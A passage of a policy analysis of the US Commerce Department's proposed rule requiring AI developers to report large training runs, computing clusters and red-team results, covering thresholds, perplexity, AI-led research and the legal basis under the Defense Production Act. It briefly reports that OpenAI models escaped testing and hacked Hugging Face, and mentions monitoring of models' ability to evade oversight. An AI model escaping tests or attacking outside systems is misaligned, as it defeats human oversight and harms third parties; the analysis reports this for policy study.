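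The three business groups all asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster or model that it had already reported and was still using. In its introduction to the rule, BIS said that a company with no changes since its last report could make "a simple notification to that effect". Companies that had answered the January 2024 survey would also have had to report only what had changed. But section 702.7 itself contained neither provision, so it was reasonable to ask BIS to add them to the binding text.

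### Penalties, confidentiality and storage

BIS proposed no new penalties. Section 702.7 would have been part of the existing survey regulations, so their subpoenas, court orders and criminal penalties would have applied. A late or incomplete report would not have given BIS the power to stop a training run.

BIS promised to treat all the answers as confidential, with the same national defense exception as in its other surveys. Under section 705(d) of the Act, as codified, anyone who willfully breaks the confidentiality rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to answer. The business groups asked BIS to state explicitly that the reports were exempt from freedom of information requests. Survey answers already had this protection, so the statement would mainly have reassured companies.

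Legal confidentiality does not prevent hacking, however, and BIS had not yet decided how to store the answers. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Under the proposed text, companies would email their notices and submit their answers in a format set by later instructions. Even a notice could have been valuable to a competitor, since it would reveal a large training run months in advance.

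Supporters and critics of the rule largely agreed that the reports needed strong security. SIIA warned against encrypting an attachment and then emailing the password separately, because an intruder who got into the inbox would have both. It recommended an isolated storage system with strict access controls, and possibly a web portal like the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses to collect statements from software makers. METR proposed end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and intended recipient read a message. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. BIS could have adopted any of these without changing what companies had to report or how often.

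Deciding how much information BIS should hold was harder. CCIA and SIIA wanted it to collect as little as possible. Chaudhry wanted it to request all the raw data from red-team tests, because an average can hide a single result that shows how to cause a catastrophe. Chaudhry also asked for anonymous profiles of the testers, including their experience and any financial ties to the company, which would have helped BIS judge whether to trust a reassuring test. But a file of a model's most dangerous answers would attract thieves, and BIS would have kept such files from several companies in one place. BIS could have compromised by collecting summaries routinely and examining the raw data at the company's offices when a result looked worrying.

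Some commenters also wanted BIS to share the information more widely. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended clear criteria for passing safety-critical findings to other bodies. Mozilla asked BIS to share what it learned about cyber threats with AI companies and open-source developers. This could have helped others fix a common weakness, but BIS would have had to remove the confidential details first or rely on the national defense exception in section 705(d).

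### Smaller developers and open-source projects

BIS certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small entities, so it did not have to prepare a detailed analysis of the effects on them. It argued that only well-resourced technology companies could reach the thresholds. Under the standard it used, a small business has at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. This standard fits AI start-ups poorly, because a start-up can raise a billion dollars and train a very large model before it sells anything. SIIA's concern about emerging start-ups therefore had some merit, although a company with that much money could also afford to file reports.

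Open-source projects, which publish their work for anyone to use and modify, raised a different problem. Mozilla said that an American programmer who contributes to such a project in their free time may not know who started it, where that person lives or what is planned, and has no control over whether the project passes a threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, added in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that such projects often have no clear owner who could report on the model weights. It feared that the paperwork and legal risk would discourage people from taking part.

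The duty applied to people who conducted a training run or obtained a cluster, and contributing some code does not obviously count as either. A run of 10^26 operations also needs a sponsor to provide roughly $140 million worth of computing. That sponsor would be much easier to identify than the owner of the finished model, and BIS could have settled the matter by placing the duty on the sponsor alone. METR expected the rule to affect only a limited number of organizations, "if any, at present", and Encode Justice supported it partly because it did not cover small entities.

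This answer would have weakened over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $140 million run would cost $35 million after four years, and more organizations would cross the same threshold. BIS expected to update its thresholds but set no timetable. Mozilla and Encode Justice both recommended a review every six months. Mozilla wanted to keep the rule from spreading to developers who were no longer at the frontier. Encode Justice was more concerned that future models could match the abilities of the most advanced ones with far fewer operations and so fall outside the rule. Raising the thresholds would have addressed Mozilla's concern but exempted more of these efficient models.

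### Was every quarter too often?

BIS chose quarterly notices to get timely information on a schedule that companies could plan around. CCIA and SIIA preferred reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. The Center for AI Policy supported the quarterly schedule.

With less frequent notices, the government could have learned of a sudden decision like Alder's much later. A 43-day run that began just after a filing date could have been over for more than four months before a semiannual notice was due, and for more than ten months before an annual one. By then, the company might have released the model and begun work on its successor. A planned run would also have appeared in only one semiannual notice before it began, so BIS would have had no second notice showing changes to the plan.

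Other commenters thought even quarterly reports were too slow. Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them. Palisade Research proposed five days for major improvements with imminent implications for national defense, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked BIS to allow reports outside the regular schedule. These proposals addressed a real gap, but a company would have had to decide whether an ability was unforeseen, or a risk imminent, before the deadline applied. A company that wanted to delay could have argued that it had expected the result or needed to repeat the test.

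Encode Justice suggested a simpler approach, in which BIS could request information in the two weeks before or after a large training run and in the two weeks before a public release. Training runs and releases are easier to identify than an unexpected ability. Encode Justice cited a news report that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a model before release, and that the team had judged the model unsafe after further review. Under the proposed schedule, BIS might not have learned of this for two and a half months. In Alder's case, BIS could have asked for the test results from January 6 instead of waiting until late February. But it would have needed to know the planned release date, which the quarterly notices did not have to include.

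## How much would the reports have shown about AI development inside companies?

Under section 702.7, as printed in the Federal Register, a company would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if it trained a large model or planned to, whether or not it meant to release the model. This would have included models trained only for the company's own researchers and models shelved after a worrying test. BIS's red-teaming questions would have covered any "developed" dual-use foundation model, including finished models never released to the public.

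This was the main strength of the design. A new model often exists inside a company for weeks or months before release, and in that time employees can put it to work, thieves can copy it and tests can go wrong. In 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A duty that began at release would not have applied to a model still in testing. (Some later laws also reach internal use.)

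But the notices themselves would have shown BIS only that a company had carried out a very large training run or obtained a very large cluster, or planned to. Many important things can happen inside an AI company without either, and the Hugging Face incident may be one of them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 operations had left the incident outside the scope of regulation.

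### Capable models below the threshold

McCandlish was arguing that outsiders overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. So Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers, could have trained most of its 2026 models without any of those training runs requiring a notice.

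The figure covers all stages of training, according to the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Even the total was too small for these models, so it would have made no difference whether the proposed rule required companies to add the stages together. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that the larger Mythos and Fable models had passed 10^26.

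It is hard to establish how many models now exceed the threshold, because no complete public count exists for 2026. Developers usually keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this rough statement had a downside for Anthropic. BIS said in 2024 that virtually no model in use had passed the threshold, based on a count by the research group Epoch AI. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would have passed it by the end of 2028. The quarterly notices would have given BIS a count of the models above the threshold.

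The forecast could still be right despite Anthropic's disclosure, because other developers may train less efficiently and cross the threshold more often. But the disclosure shows that the number of very large training runs has become a poor guide to the number of very capable models. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI systems to speed it up as they take over more of the research.

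Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, a tenth of the earlier figure. A tenfold cut would offset methods that had halved the operations needed for a given ability about every ten months since the 2023 order. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors and considered this reasonable. BIS could have made a similar change, since the order required the Secretary of Commerce to keep the thresholds up to date, but it would have had to cut them again every few years.

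BIS could also have learned about smaller models without changing the operations threshold. Operations determined who had to send a notice, but the follow-up questions were about "dual-use foundation models", which section 702.7 defined mainly by what they could do. If a company had sent a notice about one enormous run, or about a new cluster, BIS could have asked about its other models that met this definition, including those trained with a tenth as many operations. A company might have objected that the questions covered only models that met the rule's technical conditions, since BIS's introduction to the rule described the requirements as intended for those models. But BIS had the better case on the plain wording of the questions.

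That would have helped with Anthropic or OpenAI, which are likely to have had something to report, but not with a company that trained one very efficient model on a modest cluster. BIS would have received no notice from such a company, so it would have sent no questions and might never have heard of the company.

### Further training, experiments and everyday use

Much of the recent improvement in AI comes from a later stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. BIS defined training broadly enough to cover this stage, giving fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as examples. A reinforcement learning run of more than 10^26 operations would therefore have required a notice even if the developer had trained the original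 model years before.

A smaller run would have raised the counting problem again. Suppose a company has a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and spends another 10^24 teaching it to break into computer networks. If BIS treated the extra training as a separate run, the company would not have to report it, although the new version could be much more dangerous than the old one. BIS could then learn of the training only through its questions, and only if the company was reporting something else that quarter.

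Research experiments could have gone unreported in the same way. Before a large run, developers try out ideas on smaller models. A thousand experiments of 10^24 operations each add up to 10^27, ten times the threshold, and would occupy a cluster of the reportable size for more than nine months at 40% of its full speed. Yet each experiment is only 1% of the threshold, so none would require a notice. This gap matters for following internal AI development because companies use experiments to find the better methods that make the threshold obsolete.

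Companies also use computing to run models after training, which BIS's definition does not count as training because the model is not learning. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as learning from one, so a model that learned from 17 trillion tokens could generate about 50 trillion with the same amount of computing. A company could use those tokens to let the model think longer about hard problems, which often improves its answers, or to run thousands of copies as programmers and researchers.

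Reinforcement learning makes this distinction harder to draw, because the model has to generate attempts before anything can learn from them. The attempts are part of a "process by which an AI model learns", in the words of BIS's definition, so a company should probably have counted them. It is less clear whether a company should have counted the work of one model writing practice material that was later used to train another. A company could reasonably have left that work out of the total, even if it made the trained model much better.

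Cluster reports would have shown only a little about AI development inside companies. They would have shown that a company had the capacity for large experiments or heavy internal use, but not how it divided its chips among training, research and serving customers.

### The case for and against counting operations

Two papers from 2024 set out the main arguments about such thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend them as a first filter. They point out that the amount of training compute is available early, is linked to a model's cost and ability, and can be checked by outsiders against the hardware. They want regulators to use this number to decide which models deserve a closer look and then to rely on other evidence, such as tests, since they do not think the number can show whether a model is dangerous.

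Sara Hooker is much more skeptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and points out that newer small models often outperform older ones many times their size. Better data, further training and extra computing when a model is used all improve it while adding little or nothing to the computing counted toward a threshold. If governments use thresholds anyway, Hooker would prefer ones that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

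Heim and Koessler's defense fits the BIS proposal fairly well, because passing the threshold led only to questions. The developer of a harmless model that used 10^26 operations would have had to do some paperwork, and BIS could then have moved on, so the filter did not need to exclude every harmless model. The bigger worry is that a dangerous model below the threshold might have prompted no questions, and so would never have received the closer look that Heim and Koessler want.

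The 2026 evidence favors Hooker on this point, but BIS still had reason to keep the operation count, since hardly anything else gives the government warning before training starts. A lower threshold combined with a second trigger based on test results would have been a sensible compromise. Companies would have reported large runs in advance, and smaller models once testing showed dangerous abilities.

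### Would perplexity have been a better yardstick?

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed a different measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on November 22 that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) also included OpenAI's own figures, though companies rarely publish theirs.

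The calculation starts from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(average of the natural logarithm of these probabilities)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. To compare models fairly, developers would have to use the same test text, keep it out of the training data, and account for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

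Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on this and other measures, and commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal that AI companies agree on how far AI may go beyond human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

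Perplexity is attractive for a reporting system because it reflects better training methods. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, the operation count falls by half but the perplexity stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who, for this reason, called perplexity a much better measure than computing alone, though not necessarily the right one for pacing development.

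Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own curve and explaining why he would not base a limit on it alone. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) emphasized that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, because developers measure it after the initial training. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also scores lower, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

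Kaplan also thought that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as capable. And if a limit applied only to the initial training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

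The BIS definition captured reinforcement learning better than perplexity would have. BIS counted reinforcement learning as training, so a company that used a lot of compute on it could eventually have crossed the threshold, even though its perplexity figure would not have changed. Perplexity would also have been a poor trigger for notices, because a planned model has no perplexity to report. A company could forecast one, but BIS would have had trouble checking the forecast. It would have made more sense to add perplexity to the questions that BIS sent after a notice.

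Besides perplexity, Kaplan recommended tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is furthest from anything BIS proposed to collect routinely.

### Could BIS have asked how much research AI does?

Section 702.7 did not mention the use of AI to develop AI. The four red-team subjects in the 2023 order did not include it either, although one of them, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, might require some of the same skills. A company could have answered every question on BIS's basic list without saying whether people or AI systems had designed its latest model.

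BIS could still have asked companies about their use of AI to develop AI. One of its four required topics was "ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing dual-use foundation models", which plainly covers using an AI system to propose experiments, write training software and interpret the results. BIS would have had little need to rely on the catch-all topic of other safety and national security risks.

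If the Act permitted the survey, officials could also have used the catch-all to ask whether AI agents had permission to change training code without human approval, how often a monitoring system had stopped them, or whether automation was likely to bring a more capable model forward by several months. Ordinary industrial base surveys already cover research and employment, so a question about who or what does the research would have fit with them.

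Still, BIS's power to ask about this subject would have been much weaker than a standing question about it. Officials would have had to realize that the subject was important, write a question that different companies would understand in the same way, and repeat it every quarter to see a trend. If BIS had asked only for a general description of development activities, one company might truthfully have written ten pages about its AI agents and another a single sentence about "productivity tools".

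Another weakness was that BIS would have sent questions only in quarters when a company had a large training run or new cluster to report, whether past or planned. The company's use of AI in research might have doubled in a quarter when it received no questions. BIS could have filled the gap with an ordinary survey, but that would have lost the advantage of a regular schedule.

A requirement that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models was still a proposal in October 2026, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework for it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that the framework would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in this work.

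### What a filing would have shown about Anthropic in 2026

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February. These figures allow a fairly concrete test of whether BIS would have noticed the change if the 2024 rule had been in force.

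Anthropic measured AI's role in its development work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. At the level where AI leads, it can do most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 development tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, but more than 90% involved at least close collaboration with AI.

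Assume that Anthropic had a large run or a new cluster to report every quarter, and that BIS took two weeks to send its questions. BIS could then have learned the following:

| Part of the filing | What it would have contained | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly notices | Large training runs and clusters, with nothing on who did the research | April 15, July 15, October 15 |
| Answers about training and development | Perhaps a description of Claude's role, if Anthropic chose to give one | May 29, August 28, November 28 |
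| Red-team results | Perhaps tests of Claude's research skills, if Anthropic ran them and treated them as red-teaming | The same dates |
| Answers to a specific question about automation | A share below 1% in the first answer, possibly a rising one in the second, and 26% by the third | The same dates |

BIS would have had the August figure by November 28 at the latest, about ten weeks after Anthropic published it. It might have seen the trend earlier, in the answers due on August 28, which could have included figures for the spring and early summer. But BIS would have needed to ask about the share in April, when the share had only recently been close to zero. Otherwise, the filings could have described a few large training runs and some new data centers but not the complete change in how Anthropic did its research.

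BIS might also have asked about the wrong measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on decisions about what to do next at difficult points in research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. An official reading about this steady progress might not have expected the share of work led by Claude to jump from almost nothing to a quarter within six months. Part of the jump may come from the scale itself. If many tasks were already just below the level at which AI leads, a modest improvement could have moved them all past it at about the same time.

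Officials would also have had reasons to doubt the 26% figure, because Claude did the rating and a company might define "leading" generously to impress investors or strictly to avoid attention from regulators. Comparing companies would have been of little use unless BIS had prescribed the scale and asked for a sample of the tasks behind the result.

Two months later, METR conducted an outside review of the same question with extensive access to Anthropic's internal information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the evidence behind them. A confidential report could have included the redacted evidence. Even with the full evidence,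 however, researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to interpret it.

BIS could have required Anthropic to hand over that evidence, because survey answers are confidential and companies cannot withhold them for fear of helping competitors. It could also have asked OpenAI and Google for the same material, which no outside reviewer can get without their consent. But even METR's researchers, who specialize in this subject, found several plausible readings of the evidence, so the four employees budgeted for the whole survey program would have needed a lot of help interpreting it.

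## Did the Act give the government power to demand these reports?

No court appears to have ruled on whether section 705 of the Defense Production Act allowed the AI reports. In July 2024, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues noted in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that nobody had yet filed a lawsuit. BIS published the proposed rule two months later but never finalized it, so companies had no binding regulation to challenge. After Trump revoked the 2023 order, they had little reason to sue over the old survey either.

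Courts have rarely interpreted the rest of the Act. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, quotes a description of the case law as "near non-existent" and explains that presidents have seldom used the law disruptively enough to provoke much litigation. Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952) stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, but Truman had claimed that power under the Constitution, not the Act. In 2026 the Justice Department brought its first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under section 721, which lets the president block foreign takeovers. A federal court agreed to put a receiver in control of the company, Jupiter Systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order*. That case does not concern the power to collect information.

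The answer depends on the statute's wording and on how courts have treated other laws. The government had a strong legal basis for a one-time survey of AI developers. Its case for quarterly reports with no end date was weaker but still reasonable, except where its questions went beyond national defense.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from "any person". The president can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The AI survey used only a small part of this power, which would also have allowed officials to visit a data center or examine raw red-team results at a developer's offices.

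The main limit on this power is the purpose for which it can be used. The information must be "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion, to enforce or administer the Act and the regulations and orders under it. In 2003 Congress added that these purposes include studies of how well the US industrial base can support the national defense.

The 2003 sentence largely settled an old dispute over using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime. When President George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the Act in 1992, he objected that such use would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. Bullock and colleagues cite this remark as a sign that the 2023 order's aggressive peacetime use of section 705 was historically unusual and raised "potentially troubling issues" of executive overreach. But Congress later approved the kind of study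 Bush had objected to, so his remark is now a weak argument against industrial base surveys in general.

Before the government uses this power, Section 705 also requires a competent official to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government to make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. BIS could probably have met both conditions in 2024, since no other agency was routinely collecting plans for large training runs. The second would become harder to meet if another agency began to collect the same information and shared it with BIS.

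Section 706 of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) lets the government ask a court to order compliance as soon as it believes that someone has broken the Act or is about to, without waiting for a company to defy a subpoena. Section 707 protects companies from damages for complying with a rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A customer therefore could not have won damages from a developer for reporting the customer's training run to BIS under the reporting rule.

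A company that wanted to resist might have found a weakness in how the president had delegated the subpoena power. President Obama's Executive Order 13603 (2012), which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Civilian personnel*, assigned the Commerce Department to analyze industries. A later part of the order lists the functions for which agencies may issue subpoenas. The list covers priority orders, financial support for production and a few other matters, but not industry analyses.

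A company could have argued from this that BIS had no subpoena power over AI developers, but the argument would probably have failed. The list begins with "shall include", so it may not be complete, and the 2023 order separately told the Secretary of Commerce to require these reports under the Act. The government could have relied on section 706 or the criminal penalties instead of a subpoena.

### What counts as national defense, and how the government makes rules

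The Act's definition of national defense covers programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, certain aid to foreign countries, and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Two of these terms have broad definitions. Homeland security includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks in the United States and to make the country less vulnerable to them. Critical infrastructure includes any "physical or cyber-based" system so vital that its loss would debilitate national security, including economic security and public health. A model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon or a hacker shut down a power grid would therefore bear on national defense even if the military never bought it.

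The Act also has its own procedure for making rules. The U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking* exempts regulations under the Defense Production Act from the procedural sections of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The government must instead publish each regulation in the Federal Register, allow at least 30 days for public comment, consider every comment and publish written responses with the final version. It can skip the advance comment period only for temporary rules in urgent and compelling circumstances.

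BIS gave the public 30 days to comment on the AI proposal, the minimum required. It would still have had to answer the comments before issuing a final rule. The exemption does not cover the sections on judicial review, so it would not have stopped a company from challenging the final rule in court.

### The government's argument

BIS could have based its case on homeland security alone, but it relied mainly on the needs of the defense industry. In its proposed rule in the Federal Register, it tried to connect each kind of information to those needs:

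| Information | BIS's reason for wanting it | How close is the link to defense? |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans and computing clusters | To learn whether the defense industry will have the models it needs, or whether the government should support their development | Very close; ordinary surveys ask similar questions about production |
| Tests of safety and reliability | To learn which models the defense industry can use where an accident could injure or kill someone | Close for models that the military or its suppliers might use |
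| Security measures | To learn whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model | Close, for the same reason |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | To prepare for adversaries who use AI to develop weapons, and to prevent theft or misuse | Less direct for the industrial base, but close to homeland security |

BIS also cited Congress's finding, in the Act's opening section, that military production depends on the competitiveness of the whole industrial economy. This helps justify questions about commercial AI, but on its own it would also justify questions about almost any other industry, since almost any industry affects national competitiveness. The specific links in the table are more persuasive.

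Bullock and colleagues offer a stronger defense of the safety questions. They argue that testing is as much a part of a sophisticated manufacturing process as molding or machining the parts. They also note that BIS's 2018 industrial base survey on the Air Force's C-17 transport aircraft devoted more than ten pages to companies' spending on physical security and cybersecurity. On this view, asking an AI developer how it protects model weights is a fairly ordinary use of section 705.

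They also reject the claim that the president needed a national emergency, because section 705 does not mention one. In their view, the information must at most be relevant to national defense. They find that AI probably meets this test, partly because a White House science council had listed "next-generation AI" and "safe and/or secure AI" among technologies potentially significant to national security. BIS had also studied AI before, publishing an assessment of the American AI industry in 1994.

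### The opponents' argument

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), the Mercatus Center paper, makes the fullest case against the reports. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded and gives the president significant discretion. But the information must serve "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act, and Mehra reads the Act's purpose as ensuring that the country has the goods and services it needs for its defense. Without this limit, a president could question any industry about any subject by calling the answers useful.

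Mehra then argues that the AI reports did not serve this purpose. Presidents have mostly used the Act to deal with shortages and crises, such as the lack of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and the market generated more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after Biden signed the order. The order also discussed fraud, discrimination, bias and lost jobs, which have little to do with defense. Mehra concludes that officials wanted the information mainly to prepare future AI regulation.

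Mehra takes a legal test from Chamber of Commerce v. Reich, a federal appeals court decision about President Bill Clinton's order on government contractors. Clinton had based the order on a law that let the president do what he considered necessary to carry out its provisions. Mehra reads the case as requiring a clear "nexus", or connection, between an order and the purposes of the law behind it. On that reading, the AI reports would have to help the government secure the supplies and services that the Act is about, and showing that they might do some other good would not be enough.

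This argument is serious but has weaknesses. The concerns about bias and jobs come from the order's general statements of purpose, but Section 4.2(a), which created the reporting duty, was about powerful models and their security. The definition of those models gave weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control as examples. The court in Reich struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the decision gives only limited support for a strict nexus test. Mehra's reading of the Act would also rule out several of its other recent uses, including Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden's effort to speed up baby formula production.

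Mehra thinks a redrafted order could lawfully use section 705 to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to protect the country from foreign adversaries. The order would need a concrete connection to defense, a specific threat and measures tied to tangible defense needs. Mehra and the government's supporters therefore disagree mostly about how closely each question must relate to defense.

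Bullock and colleagues report that Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the order's legality more broadly. They cite a joint comment that 20 states, led by Utah, sent to NIST in February 2024. One objection in the press was that the Act is about production, not restriction, but neither the 2023 order nor the proposed rule restricted production. This objection would have been much stronger if BIS had tried to use section 705 to delay a release.

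### Does the power cover safety as well as production?

BIS has long asked about more than how much an industry can produce. *Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler* (2024) describes a 2010 assessment of counterfeit electronics, which the government began because military systems were failing more often. The assessment found weaknesses in how companies and agencies bought and tested parts. The findings led to Senate hearings and then to changes in the law on government purchases.

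This example weakens two of the opponents' arguments by showing that an industrial base survey can examine whether products are safe to rely on, and that the results can lead to new rules. A language model that gives a soldier false information, or contains a hidden flaw planted by an adversary, raises the same kind of problem as a fake chip in an aircraft.

However, officials sometimes described the AI reports as if they were general safety regulation. Rozman-Kendler told Congress that the survey would inform safety and security standards for frontier models and help develop "guardrails" for developers, though she connected these standards to the use of AI in critical infrastructure and national defense. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposed rule, it called the information vital for ensuring that AI models "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability".

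Opponents could have used these statements to argue that the defense rationale was a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department's plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the department's stated reason did not match the evidence of how it had made the decision. The government's position on AI reporting looks stronger, since most of the red-team subjects do bear on defense. But a judge might well have asked why an industrial base survey needed to set guardrails for a whole industry.

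BIS also made some of its questions broader than necessary. The proposed rule defined red-teaming to include searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so a company could have had to report tests of its model for bias in hiring decisions, which would be hard to connect to national defense. The final category of questions covered any information about a model's safety and reliability, not only in defense uses. BIS could have avoided much of the legal risk by limiting both the red-teaming definition and the final category to weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and reliability in defense or critical infrastructure.

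### Could the government require reports every quarter, with no end date?

The quarterly schedule was the most novel part of the proposal. Bullock and colleagues, who generally support the government's reading, found it unusual that the 2023 order required information on an "ongoing basis". Past surveys had recorded an industry's condition only at a particular time.

The text of section 705 gives the government's position some support. The president may "require such reports and the keeping of such records" by regulation, which is the normal way to create a standing duty. The section does not limit the government to one report per company. The Act's opening section also calls for agencies to "continuously assess" the industrial base, and Executive Order 13603 repeats the instruction in similar words.

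Opponents could reply that the instruction to assess the industrial base continuously is for agencies responsible for buying defense supplies, and BIS is not one of them. They could add that the 2003 amendment mentions "industry studies", and that a study normally has an end. The requirement to define the scope and purpose of each inquiry also fits a single survey better than a permanent one. BIS could have defined the purpose once, as following the development of the most powerful models, but that purpose would limit the inquiry less the longer it continued.

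The government already collects one set of regular reports under the Act. Every year, companies that export weapons must tell the Commerce Department about offsets, which are side deals that foreign governments demand in return for buying American arms. A government might require the seller to have some parts made in the buyer's country. By May 2024, the department had sent Congress 28 annual reports on these deals.

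This precedent helps both sides. It shows that a recurring report can work under the Act, but the offset reports rest on section 723, in which Congress specifically asked for an annual report on offsets. Congress never passed a similar section on AI. Opponents could ask why Congress needed section 723 if section 705 already allowed regular reports on any defense subject. The government could answer that section 723 requires the department to report to Congress, while section 705 only permits it to collect information.

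The lack of an end date is less of a concern because section 705 applies only while the Act is in force and for two years afterward. The White House must also renew its approval of any federal questionnaire at least every three years. The wording probably allows quarterly reports, but BIS could have strengthened its case by ending the duty after two or three years unless it made a new finding that the information was still necessary.

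### Did the power reach companies with no defense contract?

This objection is weaker because section 705 applies to "any person". The Act has a separate term, "defense contractor", for someone with a contract to supply the government for national defense, and Congress did not use that term in section 705.

The Act can also be read more narrowly. It defines the "domestic industrial base" as domestic sources that provide materials or services for national defense, or "would be reasonably expected to provide" them. It defines a domestic source partly by the work a business does under a contract with the United States. Together, the two definitions could be read to exclude a company with no government contract from the industrial base.

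This reading is hard to defend. Congress included companies that the country could reasonably expect to supply its needs in the future, and this reading would leave little room for them. The sentence added in 2003 also refers to the "United States industrial base", a slightly different phrase that the Act does not define. BIS's 2015 survey rule already covers distant suppliers, and Rozman-Kendler listed healthcare products and textiles, apparel and footwear among the subjects of past surveys.

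The leading AI developers have since come much closer to the defense industry. By February 2026, Anthropic had a Pentagon contract, and several competitors had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for using their models (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The objection would now matter mainly for companies that only rent out computing power, for universities, and for new developers with no government customers. Even a cloud company with no defense business could probably have been expected to supply computing in an emergency.

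### How much would courts defer to the government?

Two recent lines of Supreme Court decisions made any new use of an old law riskier. In June 2024, the Court ended Chevron deference in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, a dispute over a Commerce Department fishing rule. For about forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law even when they would have read it differently. Judges now have to decide for themselves what the law means.

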